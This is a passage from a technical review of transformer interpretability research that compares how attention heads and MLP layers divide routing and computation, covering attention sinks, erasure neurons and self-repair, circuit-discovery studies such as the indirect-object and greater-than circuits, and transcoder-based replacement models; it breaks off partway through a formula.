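| Year to following year | 92% | 0% | 87% | 83% | 79% |
| Adjective to comparative | 91% | 20% | 82% | 92% | 63% |

The damage was mostly specific to the relation, which is impressive for heads chosen from weights alone. But the researchers removed up to 150 heads at a time, so the result doesn't show that a few heads hold each relation. Removing heads, like removing whole layers, also can't show whether they change information or move it.

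In GPT-2 XL, 38% of the classified heads implemented relations from more than one of the four categories (knowledge, grammar, translation and simple operations on words), compared with 11% in Llama-3.1 70B. The method covers only relations between single tokens. It also leaves out the QK circuit, so it can't show when a head would use a relation it stores.

### Facts in the attention weights

Most work on factual recall has looked for facts in MLPs, but nothing in the mathematics requires them to be there. Nichani and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer that reads a subject and a relation hidden among irrelevant tokens and has to give the answer. They proved that it can store the facts in either of two places:

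- Without an MLP, heads pick out the subject and the relation, and their value and output matrices send each one to the sum of its possible answers, as in the France table.
- With an MLP, heads copy the subject and the relation unchanged, and the MLP looks up the pair.

In both cases, the number of parameters needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts. The proofs assume that different relations never share an answer. When Nichani and colleagues trained such models, the number of facts a model could learn depended mainly on its total size. For a set of 1,024 facts, they could shrink the MLP and enlarge the attention layer while keeping accuracy near 100%, but the attention layer always had to be large enough to pick out the relevant tokens.

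*Paying Attention to Facts* (2025) also treats an attention layer as a store of facts, and finds that a layer of the same size can hold more of them if its heads have wider value and output matrices and narrower query and key matrices. So attention layers too have a trade-off between choosing which tokens to attend to and storing facts.

In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025), researchers placed facts in a transformer's MLP and checked whether the model used them or memorised the facts in its attention weights instead. The model relied on the MLP more than 99% of the time when they fixed the value and output matrices to the identity and removed the residual connections. These changes were enough to separate the roles of attention and the MLP clearly, but ordinary models have neither change.

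Both attention and MLP layers matter in large trained models. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) measures how much more a model's factual words depend on a group of layers than its function words do. The difference was 9.85 when the researchers removed MLPs, 7.06 when they removed attention and 9.82 when they removed both. If each kind of layer held a separate share of the facts, we would expect removing both to do more damage than removing either one. The result fits better with the idea that facts need both kinds of layer in turn, though it doesn't show which kind stores them.

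The balance can also vary within a family of models. Choe and colleagues placed factual recall mainly in the MLPs of Llama models, but in LLaMA-3.2-3B, blocking early attention layers clearly reduced how much information about a subject the researchers could read from its vector. Restoring activations in the same model had shown no clear role for attention. The disagreement between the two methods and the small sample of 100 facts per model are reasons not to put much weight on either result.

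Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, studied what heads write just before a model names the second of two related entities. In Llama-3.1-8B, a linear classifier identified which of five relations the sentence expressed with 91% accuracy from the heads' separate outputs, compared with 86% from the MLP's state. Accuracy fell to 65% when they kept only what the heads had brought from the first entity's last token, so much of the information about the relation comes from other words in the sentence. The classifier's accuracy doesn't show that the model uses this information.

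### Is a stored map a computation?

One can argue that all of this is still moving information and only changes how it is encoded. The best evidence comes from Gould and colleagues. The output matrix does not map the first MLP's vector for "Monday" to "Monday", so even copying the word requires a translation. They trained a linear map to do this translation, and it recovered the original token for 97% of 1,000 tokens not seen in training. A successor head also applies one fixed matrix to the same kind of vector, but the output matrix maps the result to "Tuesday". No information is gained or lost, because "Monday" can be worked out from "Tuesday", so on this view copying and counting up by one are the same operation with different labels.

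I think this argument would apply equally to MLPs that recall facts. An MLP that uses a table to turn "France" into "Paris" also has one fixed answer per input, yet few people would say it merely re-encodes its input. If recall by MLPs counts as computing, heads should be held to the same standard. The labels also aren't arbitrary, because the output matrix determines which vector produces the word "Tuesday", and a model that outputs "Monday" instead gets the text wrong.

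It is harder to tell whether the association comes from the head's matrix or was already in the vector it reads. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives a construction where the subject's vector already contains every attribute in a separate block. Each relation has its own head, whose value matrix extracts the right block. The head turns "France" into "Paris", but this is still routing with some re-encoding. In the attention-only construction of Nichani and colleagues, the vectors are random, so a country's vector contains no information about its capital. The head's matrix has to supply the fact, which counts as computation by the definitions used here.

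Trained heads probably fall between these two. For successor heads, the order of the items is largely in the code that the head reads, since the last-digit classifier worked on sequences it had not seen in training. The head adds the step to the next item. For facts, MLPs often add a subject's attributes to its vector before any head reads it, which favours re-encoding. Elhelo and Geva's scores suggest instead that the head supplies the fact, because they start from raw token vectors that no MLP has processed. But training could have put something about Paris into the raw vector for "France", and the score would be high in that case too. To test this, one could fit a new linear map to half of the countries and try it on the rest. If it gave the correct capitals for those, the vectors must already have contained them.

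## When do MLPs decide where information goes?

MLPs often add attributes to a word's vector before a head carries them elsewhere. They can also affect whether a later head attends to that word at all. Earlier MLPs have contributed to both vectors in the attention score x_iᵀ W_QK x_j. Suppose a neuron at position i has activation a and output vector w. Ignoring normalisation, it changes the score by

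a (wᵀ W_QK x_j)

A neuron at position j with activation a and output vector w would change a later head's attention score from position i to position j by a (x_iᵀ W_QK w). A neuron at position i can also change this score. Neither neuron moves information between positions, but both can change what the head moves.

Suppose a head gives a useful earlier word a score of 2 and the first token a score of 0, so their attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If a neuron at the current position raises the first token's score by 5, the useful word's weight falls to 0.05. If the head also writes almost nothing when it attends to the first token, the neuron has switched the head off.

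### Neurons that switch heads off

An attention head's weights must sum to one, so it always attends to something. Many heads put their spare attention on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues examined this in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), using a 24-layer GPT-2 model with a start-of-text marker as the first token. For the median head, the vectors written from other tokens were on average 19.4 times as long as the vector written from the marker. The marker's vector is also the same for every text, so it gives later layers no information about the text's content.

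To find neurons that might use this as a switch, they gave each pair of a neuron and a head the score

h = wᵀ W_QK x_start

where w is the neuron's output vector, scaled to length 1, and x_start is the marker's vector. If h is positive, the neuron increases the head's attention to the marker when it is active.

Gurnee and colleagues then tested the layer-4 neuron that scored highest for one of the heads in layer 5. They removed the neuron's contribution from that head's input at the current token, without changing any other component's input. Where the neuron had been active, the head's attention to the marker fell and the head's output grew. They give five more examples of neurons that increase or decrease a head's output, three of which act on the same head.

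This is good causal evidence, because the deletion affects only one path. However, it shows a change in the size of a head's output, not in what the model predicts. The neuron also mainly controls how strongly the head acts, rather than which word it reads from. Raising the marker's score shrinks the weights on all other tokens by the same factor, so a word that had twice the weight of another still does. To redirect a head, a neuron would have to change the scores of those other tokens by different amounts. The formula allows this, since wᵀ W_QK x_j varies with j.

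A model might need MLP neurons to switch off an attention head when text repeats. An induction head, which looks up what followed a token last time, is unhelpful if the token has had several continuations. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) conjectured that neurons could keep induction heads from activating in such cases.

### How MLPs create the sink

No one seems to have directly replicated the findings on these switching neurons in newer models. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracked neurons that recur across five separately trained models and found that removing them clearly harms predictions, but it studied only GPT-2. The evidence from newer models is mostly about how the first token comes to attract attention.

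Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, traced this in Llama models. The first position can attend only to itself, so its attention output isn't mixed with anything. Later positions average over many vectors, which makes their outputs shorter. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the average length was 0.87 at the first position and 0.59 by position 64. MLPs in the first two blocks amplify this difference and write a large vector that points in nearly the same direction whatever the first token is.

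Most heads in this model attended strongly to the first position even without the start marker. About 94% of heads gave that position a weight above 0.3 with the marker, compared with 89% without it, and from the third layer on there was almost no difference. In Mistral-7B, unlike the Llama models, the figure fell from 87% to 2% without the marker.

*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traced most of the amplification in LLaMA-2 to a single neuron. Setting that neuron's output to zero greatly reduced the length of the first token's vector, and the paper reports similar neurons in LLaMA-1, LLaMA-3 and Mistral. Length alone can't explain the attention, though, because the model normalises each vector before it reaches a head. Peng and colleagues point out that later layers receive only the vector's direction, which its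 large length keeps stable.

In the GPT-2 study, the early MLPs write the same vector for every text, which creates a place where heads can put spare attention. The query at the current position, not these MLPs, determines when a head uses that place.

A gate on a head's output, like the one Qiu and colleagues added, can also silence the head. If sinks exist to silence heads, gates should make sinks less necessary. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) partly fits this prediction. Adding gates to ordinary attention layers greatly reduced the unusually large activations that accompany sinks, but didn't remove them. These activations also persist in Qwen3.5 models, which have such gates.

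### Erasing what earlier layers wrote

*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) reports that in LLaMA-2 13B, the large vector at the first token stays in the residual stream until the last few layers, where MLPs and attention heads together erase it. Elhage and colleagues had already suspected that some neurons and heads perform this kind of "memory management". Anything a layer writes stays in the stream until another layer removes it, and the stream has limited space. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers typically contain 100 neurons for every dimension of the stream.

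A neuron can erase what the stream holds along a direction if its input and output weights are opposite. Suppose the stream contains 3u, where u is a vector of length 1. A ReLU neuron with input weights u and output weights −u has an activation of 3 and writes −3u, which cancels the 3u. With output weights of −0.7u, it would leave 0.9u.

Elhage and colleagues noticed that some neurons have a very negative cosine similarity between their input and output weights. They warned that these neurons might delete information only under certain conditions. The neuron in the first worked example has a cosine of −0.71, but it removes a only when b is absent, which is how the MLP computes a AND b. A negative cosine can therefore mean that a neuron is clearing information or that it is computing.

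Gurnee and colleagues found that almost all neurons that were active most of the time in GPT-2 and Pythia-160M had nearly opposite input and output weights. Most of these neurons were in the first quarter of the layers. Their frequent activity fits the idea that they clear information generally better than the idea that they test for a specific condition, but Gurnee and colleagues listed the finding among the results they did not fully understand.

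The pattern is different in newer models. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) compared the weights of neurons in 12 models, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. In early and middle layers, neurons tended to strengthen the directions they detect, while neurons that weaken them appeared mostly in the last few layers. One late neuron had weights that should suppress "again", but it sometimes reinforced the word where "again" was a plausible continuation. So weights alone don't reliably show what a neuron does. Gerstner and Schütze did not test the effect of removing neurons, which they left for later work.

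The clearest causal demonstration of erasure involves attention heads. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) followed the output b of one first-layer head through a four-layer model. They measured how much of b remained in the residual stream a with the ratio (a · b)/|b|². The ratio stayed near 1 until the third attention layer, where it fell to 0.12. Six of that layer's eight heads were writing the opposite of b. When Janiak and colleagues removed b from the values these heads read, the ratio stayed at 0.91, which shows that the heads were responding to b and not writing its opposite by coincidence.

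In larger models, late MLPs also undo some of what attention has written. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that late MLPs in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model often lowered the logit of the model's top prediction across 1,209 factual prompts. When they replaced the output of an attention layer that supported this prediction, the MLPs lowered the logit less. If the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, this change and compensation by later attention layers together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

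In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found that small sets of neurons account for much of the MLPs' response to the removal of an attention head. When they removed one late head in Llama-7B on the tokens where it contributed most, a single neuron made up for at least a tenth of the head's contribution in over 40% of cases. The neurons involved varied between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten compensating neurons on more than 16% of the tokens.

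These neurons may adjust the model's confidence more than they free up space. Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons that suppress a group of tokens, such as years, become common at the very end of the model and are active far more often when the next token is from that group. They suggest that such neurons respond when a token is plausible but not certain.

### How erasure distorts credit

Researchers often estimate what a component contributes by multiplying its output by the matrix that produces the logits. This method, direct logit attribution, assumes that later components don't cancel that output. Rushing and Nanda give a simple case where one does. An early component adds x to a logit, and a later one subtracts 0.7x in response. Direct logit attribution attributes x to the first component, but removing that component lowers the logit by only 0.3x, because the subtraction disappears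 too.

Janiak and colleagues built prompts to exploit this. One ends with "either on the top or on the", and the model predicts "bottom". Direct attribution gave their first-layer head considerable credit for the model's preference for "bottom" over "top". They then replaced the head's input with unrelated text, and the credit hardly changed. The head had been writing something that resembled "bottom" regardless of the text, and later heads were removing it. They chose the words in these prompts to match the head's output, so the examples show that the error is possible but not how often it happens.

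Some of the evidence on the division of labour may have the same problem. For example, Geva and colleagues counted how often attention layers wrote the answer in factual recall, but didn't account for what later layers did with it. Removing layers can cause the opposite error. If late MLPs stop suppressing a prediction once an attention layer is gone, the layer looks less important than it was in the intact model.

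Rushing and Nanda found that perhaps 30% of this compensation comes from the final normalisation rather than from erasure. Removing a head usually shortens the vector in the residual stream, so normalisation scales up what remains.

### Gates and experts

MLPs can also select a path for a token without affecting any head. Most recent language models use gated MLPs, which compute

m(x) = W_down (σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

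where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each neuron has two sets of input weights, and the value from one scales the value from the other. In an example from Gerstner and Schütze, the gate responds when a verb should come next and the other input responds to "review". The neuron then strengthens "review" only where a verb fits.

A gate can also compute. Suppose a head has already brought bit a to the position that holds bit b. If the gate reads b, the other input reads a, and σ is SiLU, then the neuron's value is SiLU(b) · a. This is 0.73 when both bits are 1 and exactly 0 otherwise. W_down can rescale the 0.73 to 1, so one gated neuron produces a AND b.

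A mixture-of-experts model makes a coarser selection. Smithline and Mascioli used a version that shifted some of the work into attention. Its router computes softmax(W_r x) and sends the token to the expert with the highest value. If the experts are on different chips, the vector may travel between chips, but the result returns to the same position in the text.

Gating and routing are selection rather than movement, because gates and routers use only the vector at their own position. An attention head's output at that position also depends on the vectors at other positions.

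Selecting an expert can still change where heads attend. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) identified a small set of experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B that produce its attention sinks. Removing these experts reduced attention to the sink tokens by around 90% or more. A survey, *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), adds that routers give these experts especially high scores at sink tokens. The router chooses an expert at one position, and heads at other positions then attend to what that expert wrote there. This is stronger evidence than the length of a vector that MLPs in newer models affect attention. Removing these experts also damages the model's reasoning and coherence, but we can't attribute all of that harm to the missing sinks.

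### Heads that activate particular neurons

MLPs also depend on attention. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied next-token neurons, whose output vectors closely match the vector for one token and so promote that token. They selected 40 such neurons from each of the last five layers of GPT-2 Large and found which 20 of 10,000 prompts activated each one most. For each prompt, they took the dot product of every earlier head's output with the neuron's input weights, which measures how much the head helps to activate the neuron.

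Some heads activated a neuron only in certain contexts. One head activated the neuron that promotes "as" when the text was "as early" or "as high", but not in "such as" or "so long as". The neuron that promotes "number" received input from one head in phrases like "number one" and from another in phrases like "mobile number". Different heads can therefore detect different contexts for predicting the same word and act through the same neuron.

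To check such patterns on a larger scale, Neo and colleagues had GPT-4 describe when each head was active and then use the description to classify new prompts. The average score was 0.575, compared with 0.5 for guessing, so most descriptions were of little use. When they removed individual heads, the probability of the neuron's token fell more on prompts where the head had been active than on others. The difference was statistically significant in three sizes of GPT-2 (p was about 0.00001 or lower), but the changes in probability were small.

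This test is less specific than the one on switching neurons. Removing a head removes everything it writes, so the effect may not pass through the neuron in question. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this problem by deleting one neuron's contribution to one head. The dot products also don't show how a head recognises a context. The head may detect a relation through its attention pattern, or it may only move a feature from an earlier word, in which case the neuron does the rest of the recognition.

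*On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) describes a similar connection to a gated neuron. When a sentence's subject is plural, one head's output has a positive product with the neuron's gate weights and a negative product with its other input weights. The neuron's value is then negative, which promotes plural verb forms in several languages other than English.

### Control in both directions

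Even in these cases, only attention carries information between positions, except in designs that feed an MLP several positions at once. The cases also fit the idea that MLPs compute, since working out whether a head should be active is a computation.

GPT-2 neurons that turn attention heads off contradict the assumption that attention alone determines where information goes. If routing means selecting which information goes where, these neurons take part in it. They can also reasonably be described as only computing a signal, which the head then uses to route information. But that description makes the split between routing and computing less useful for explaining a model's behaviour, because the reason a head didn't attend to a word may be in an earlier MLP.

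Some results require both an MLP and an attention head. Suppose a is a bit at position j, and b is 1 when exactly one of two properties is present at position i and 0 otherwise. An MLP can compute b and use it to turn a head on, so that the head writes a to position i when b is 1 and almost nothing when b is 0. The output is then a AND b. The MLP could not compute this alone, because a is at another position. Without the MLP, the attention score could not be high only when b is 1, because for a given x_j the score is linear in x_i, and no linear function is high only when exactly one of two properties is present.

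## Why did early circuit studies concentrate on attention heads?

If a model can need both an MLP and an attention head to compute a result such as a AND b, an account that covers only heads may leave out part of the computation. Many early studies of circuits, which are subsets of a model's components and connections that account for particular behaviours, took this risk by concentrating on heads. The best-known early circuit in a language model consists entirely of attention heads. The researchers concentrated on heads for practical reasons and did not claim that MLPs were unimportant.

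### Heads were easier to read

Elhage and colleagues mostly studied models without MLPs, partly because MLPs were harder to understand. They called this omission a "major weakness" of their work. They also focused on attention heads because earlier circuit research had dealt with vision models, which had nothing like them, and because studying heads in isolation made the mathematics simpler. Since MLPs hold most of a transformer's parameters and many heads interact with them, Elhage and colleagues expected to understand less than a third of a model's parameters this way.

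Attention heads are fewer than MLP neurons and easier to interpret. GPT-2 Small, the 12-layer model in most of these studies, has 144 heads and 36,864 MLP neurons. A head's attention pattern shows which words it reads from. A neuron gives only one number per token, so a researcher has to collect passages that activate it and guess what they share. Often they share nothing, because many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes this as a central obstacle to including MLPs in circuits.

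Another reason for concentrating on attention heads is that only they move information between positions. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) focused on heads for this reason, since its task requires that movement. This is a good reason to include heads, but it doesn't justify leaving MLPs out.

### The indirect object circuit

Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, "Mary", and the obvious wrong answer is the subject, "John". They measured performance by subtracting the logit of the wrong name from the logit of the right one. The average difference was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

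One can solve the task by finding all the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and giving the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads, in seven classes, that do roughly this:

| Class | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
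| Induction | 4 | Do the same by attending to the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the end of the prompt, read this signal and reduce the name movers' attention to "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Mostly take over if the name movers are missing |

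They found the heads by working backwards from the output with path patching. Ordinary activation patching changes a component's output for everything that comes later, whereas path patching changes it only along chosen paths. To test whether a head h directly affects a later component r, they:

1. ran the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and saved the activations from both runs;
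2. ran the original sentence again with h's output from the other version and all other heads held at their original outputs, and saved what r would then receive;
3. ran the original sentence once more, changing only what r receives, and measured the change in the logit difference.

Using this test with the final logits as r, Wang and colleagues found the three name movers, which gave "Mary" 59% of their attention on average. When they passed a name through these heads' OV matrices, it was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time. With the name movers' queries as r, they found the S-inhibition heads, and further rounds of the test led them back to the heads that detect the repetition.

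The search did not include MLPs as candidates and effectively treated them as part of the connections between heads. The model recomputes MLPs in step 2, so any effect h has on r through them counts as a direct effect of h.

An appendix does test the MLPs. Knocking out any single MLP made little difference, except for the first, whose removal made the model prefer "John". Knocking out the other eleven together also made the model prefer "John", with a logit difference of −1.1. The task therefore depends on the later MLPs in some way, but losing eleven MLP layers would probably ruin most behaviours, so the result doesn't show what these MLPs contribute.

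### What the faithfulness score covers

Wang and colleagues tested whether the 26 heads were enough by replacing the other heads' outputs with averages over sentences containing three different names. The circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's, so they gave it a faithfulness of 87%. All twelve of the model's MLPs stayed in place during this test, so the 87% is the score for the 26 heads and the MLPs together.

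A high score also doesn't guarantee that a circuit is complete. A simpler version with 13 heads came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the circuit with 26. The larger circuit includes the additional heads because the model has redundant components. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because the backup heads took over.

They therefore added a stricter test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checks whether the two still perform alike. The circuit passed when they removed random sets of heads or a whole class of heads. But when they searched for the worst cases, they found sets whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between the circuit and the model, almost as large as the original logit difference. The model must have ways of solving the task that the circuit lacks. These sets were hard to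 interpret because they mixed heads from several classes.

The account did correctly predict one kind of error. If the model relies on repetition, repeating "Mary" as well should cause mistakes. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one, and the model then rated the wrong name as more likely in 23% of cases. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the model made this error in only 0.4% of cases. This is good evidence for the role of repetition, and it doesn't depend on knocking out any part of the model.

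Wang and colleagues describe the heads in their circuit as routing information between the names. However, whether a name has occurred before depends on two positions, and neither contains that information beforehand. By the definitions used earlier, a head that detects the repetition computes something. They didn't examine the weights to see how the duplicate token heads recognise a repeated name, and the first MLP may help by preparing the vectors that these heads compare. Still, the best-known circuit made only of heads probably includes some that do more than move information.

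### A circuit in a model without MLPs

Heimersheim and Janiak (2023), in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, avoided the problem by studying a model without MLPs. A docstring describes a function in a program and, by convention, lists the function's arguments in order. If the arguments are "load", "size", "files" and "last", and the docstring has just described "size", the model should predict "files". *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes the circuit as eight main heads that build on each other's outputs in three steps. Heimersheim and Janiak estimated that the circuit recovers at most half of the model's performance.

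According to *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024), the model gets the right argument only 60% to 65% of the time, and its creators released it specifically to make interpretability research easier. The circuit shows that heads can carry out a fairly complicated lookup by themselves. Like circuits in other attention-only models, it doesn't show how an ordinary model would divide the work between attention and MLPs.

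### Including MLPs in the search

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, also used path patching on GPT-2 Small, but they included the 12 MLPs as candidates alongside the 144 heads. They used prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next token should be a number above 32. They measured the total probability of the valid years minus that of the invalid ones, which averaged 81.7%. For the patched version of each prompt, they changed the last two digits of the start year to 01.

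The last four MLPs, in layers 8 to 11 (counting from 0), and one head were the main direct contributors to the output. Seven heads in all supplied the start year. They attended to "32", and their output favoured that token most. The MLPs in layers 9 and 10 then boosted the years above 32, while the one in layer 11 mainly boosted the first 50 or so years. The layer-8 MLP affected the output mostly through the later MLPs. When the original prompt reached only this circuit and the altered prompt reached everything else, the model scored 72.7%, about 89% of its normal result.

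This is one of the clearest examples of heads moving information and MLPs computing with it. But the comparison may be less general than it looks. Hanna and colleagues point out that the MLPs could have memorised which years follow which. When GPT-2 Small is given the year a war ended and prompted for the year it started, it uses the same circuit and wrongly predicts a later year.

The study also shows why researchers had found MLPs hard to interpret. No single neuron in the layer-10 MLP can compare the years, because each neuron's output vector is fixed and the years that need boosting are different for 1732 and 1780. The ten most important neurons together produce a rough version of the right pattern, and adding more makes it sharper.

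Dunefsky and colleagues re-examined this MLP with a transcoder, a sparse and more interpretable substitute trained to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. They ran 100 versions of the prompt and switched off all but the transcoder features or neurons whose activity varied most. A handful of features recovered most of the model's performance, but it took many more neurons to do as well. The most important features were also easy to describe because each responds to start years in a certain range and boosts the years that follow.

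The substitute never fully matched the original MLP, and adding the 24th feature, which boosted all years about equally, sharply reduced performance. Even so, part of the difficulty with MLPs seems to have come from studying them neuron by neuron.

### What a head's label can hide

Heads can be the wrong unit as well. Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads pass on two signals, one for which name occurred twice and one for where it first occurred. To separate them, they replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Let T be 1 if the name signal is right, 0 if it is unrelated and −1 if it points to the other name. Let P be 1 if the position signal is right and −1 if it is reversed. The logit difference was then approximately

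2.31P + 0.99T

If only the position signal is reversed, the equation gives −1.32 (Wang and colleagues measured −0.99), so the model answers "John". *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, still includes this equation in its account of the task. But Wang and colleagues didn't know what the position signal was. They expected it to mostly represent the distance between the first "John" and the second.

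Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, found a different answer by training sparse autoencoders on the outputs of attention layers and looking for features that mattered to the task. In layer 5, three features responded to a repeated name, depending on whether its first occurrence came before or after "and".

They confirmed this without the autoencoders. They took sentences with different names and with extra text in two places, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". Replacing the outputs of the two attention layers that contain the induction heads with outputs from these sentences preserved 93% of the effect on the logit difference. Using outputs from sentences where the only change was "alongside" in place of "and" preserved just 43%.

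The earlier study identified the right heads but not the information they passed on. The label "induction head" describes where a head attends, but the head's output can carry different features in different sentences. Kissane and colleagues estimate that about 90% of the heads in GPT-2 Small have several unrelated roles, which makes such labels even less reliable.

Their own method left out MLPs too. They built a tool that traces features back through earlier attention layers, but it stops at MLPs because it cannot trace features through an MLP's nonlinear function.

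### How counting edges favours attention

Many newer methods rank edges (the connections between components) and keep the highest-scoring ones. These methods usually include MLPs, but the way researchers count edges can still make attention look more important.

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, used such a method to study anchoring, where an irrelevant number in a prompt pulls the answer towards it. They gave four Qwen and Llama models multiple-choice questions and estimated how much each edge affected the choice between the right answer and the one that matched the irrelevant number. They took the top 5% of edges as the circuit.

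Edges from one head to another made up 68% to 80% of these circuits, but this doesn't show that attention contributed most, because such edges made up 95% to 96% of all the edges that Owusu and colleagues scored. A random selection of the same size would have contained more of them. Edges between heads and MLPs made up only 4% to 5% of all the scored edges but 18% to 31% of the circuits.

We can get the 95% from the architecture alone. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 heads and one MLP per layer, and each head has three inputs (for its queries, keys and values). Between one layer and any later layer there are therefore:

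- 28 × 28 × 3 = 2,352 edges from heads to heads
- 28 × 3 = 84 edges from the MLP to heads
- 28 edges from heads to the MLP
- 1 edge from MLP to MLP

Head-to-head edges make up 95.4% of this total before any training. They would be a tiny fraction of it if each neuron counted as a separate component. In GPT-2 Small, which has 12 heads and 3,072 neurons per layer, head-to-head edges make up 90% of the total when each MLP counts as one component, but less than 0.005% when each neuron does.

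The next table compares the edges available in Qwen2.5-7B with those in its circuit for low irrelevant numbers. The last column and the 0.04% come from the counts above.

| Type of edge | Share of all edges | Share of circuit | Fraction selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head to head | 95.0% | 68.0% | 3.6% |
| Between heads and MLPs | 4.6% | 30.8% | About a third |
| MLP to MLP | 0.04% | 0.7% | Over 80% |

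Owusu and colleagues suggest that MLPs contribute mainly through their connections with attention rather than with other MLPs. MLP-to-MLP edges make up a small share of the circuit's edges, but this is weak support because the model has only 378 such edges and the circuit includes most of them.

The high selection rates don't show that MLPs matter more than attention, either. An edge from an MLP carries the combined output of thousands of neurons, while an edge from a head carries the output of only one of the 28 heads in its layer, so we would expect a typical MLP edge to have a larger effect. Splitting the MLPs into smaller parts would lower their selection rate and raise their share of the edges without changing the model.

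### The case for studying heads

For some tasks, heads are a sensible place to start. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2026) reports that a model with one layer, two heads and no MLPs can learn to identify the indirect object perfectly, so the task doesn't require an MLP. GPT-2 Small may well do it differently, since it learned the task as a small part of predicting ordinary text. Elhage and colleagues also found understandable circuits in ordinary models that involved only heads and token vectors.

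A stronger argument is that many behaviours depend on why a head attends where it does, which neither Kissane and colleagues' autoencoders nor Dunefsky and colleagues' transcoders explain. Another line of work starts from the attention score itself. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits W_QK into pairs of directions u_k and v_k with strengths σ_k, so that

s_ij = Σ_k σ_k (x_iᵀ u_k)(v_kᵀ x_j)

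In GPT-2 Small this sum has about 64 terms per head. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, found that 20 or fewer of these terms, and often just two or three, usually accounted for an attention score in the indirect object task. They used the directions corresponding to those terms to trace which earlier heads had influenced the score, and left MLPs for later work.

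Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, include MLPs among the possible causes of a head's attention to a chosen token. Their method, ACC++, splits the residual stream into the token vector and the outputs of earlier heads and MLPs. It measures what each part contributes along each direction, then removes the most important contributions one by one until the head's attention to the token falls below a threshold. The removed contributions count as the causes.

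Suppose a head gives a name a score of 3 and the only other token a score of 0, so the name gets 95% of the attention. An earlier MLP contributed 2.5 of the 3, an earlier head contributed 1, and everything else contributed −0.5. Removing the MLP's contribution lowers the attention to 62%, and removing the earlier head's as well lowers it to 38%. If the threshold is 50%, ACC++ returns both the MLP and the earlier head, and the MLP is the main reason the head attends to the name.

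Repeating this for each earlier head gives a circuit for a single prompt from one run of the model. For the indirect object task in GPT-2 Small, these circuits averaged 85 components and 154 edges, compared with 205 and 639 for an older version of the method. Franco and colleagues also had a language model describe what each edge carries and tested whether the description fitted new examples. By their criterion, 63% of the edges were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, so the method may become less informative in larger models.

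The circuits also differed between prompts. In GPT-2 Small they depended strongly on which name came first, while in Pythia-160M they depended more on small changes in wording. When Franco and colleagues translated the task into other languages, the models reused many of the same components, but the information passed between them was often specific to the language. Wang and colleagues had averaged over both name orders and 15 sentence templates, so their single circuit probably combines several mechanisms.

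ACC++ still has a bias towards heads. Every edge in its circuits ends at a head, because the method explains attention weights and MLPs don't have any. It can identify an MLP as the reason a head attends to a word, but it doesn't trace that MLP's inputs or what the MLP computed from them. In the greater-than task, it can explain why heads attend to the start year, but not how the late MLPs turn that year into a set of later ones.

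## How do replacement models treat attention, and what do they miss?

The best-known replacement models break the MLPs down into interpretable features but take the attention patterns as given, which is the opposite gap to ACC++. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built such replacements for Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small 18-layer research model.

### From a prompt to a graph

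Instead of an ordinary transcoder for each MLP, Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features read the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If x_l is the vector that enters the MLP in layer l, the CLT computes

a_l = σ(E_l x_l)

ŷ_l = Σ_{k ≤ l} D_{k→l} a_k

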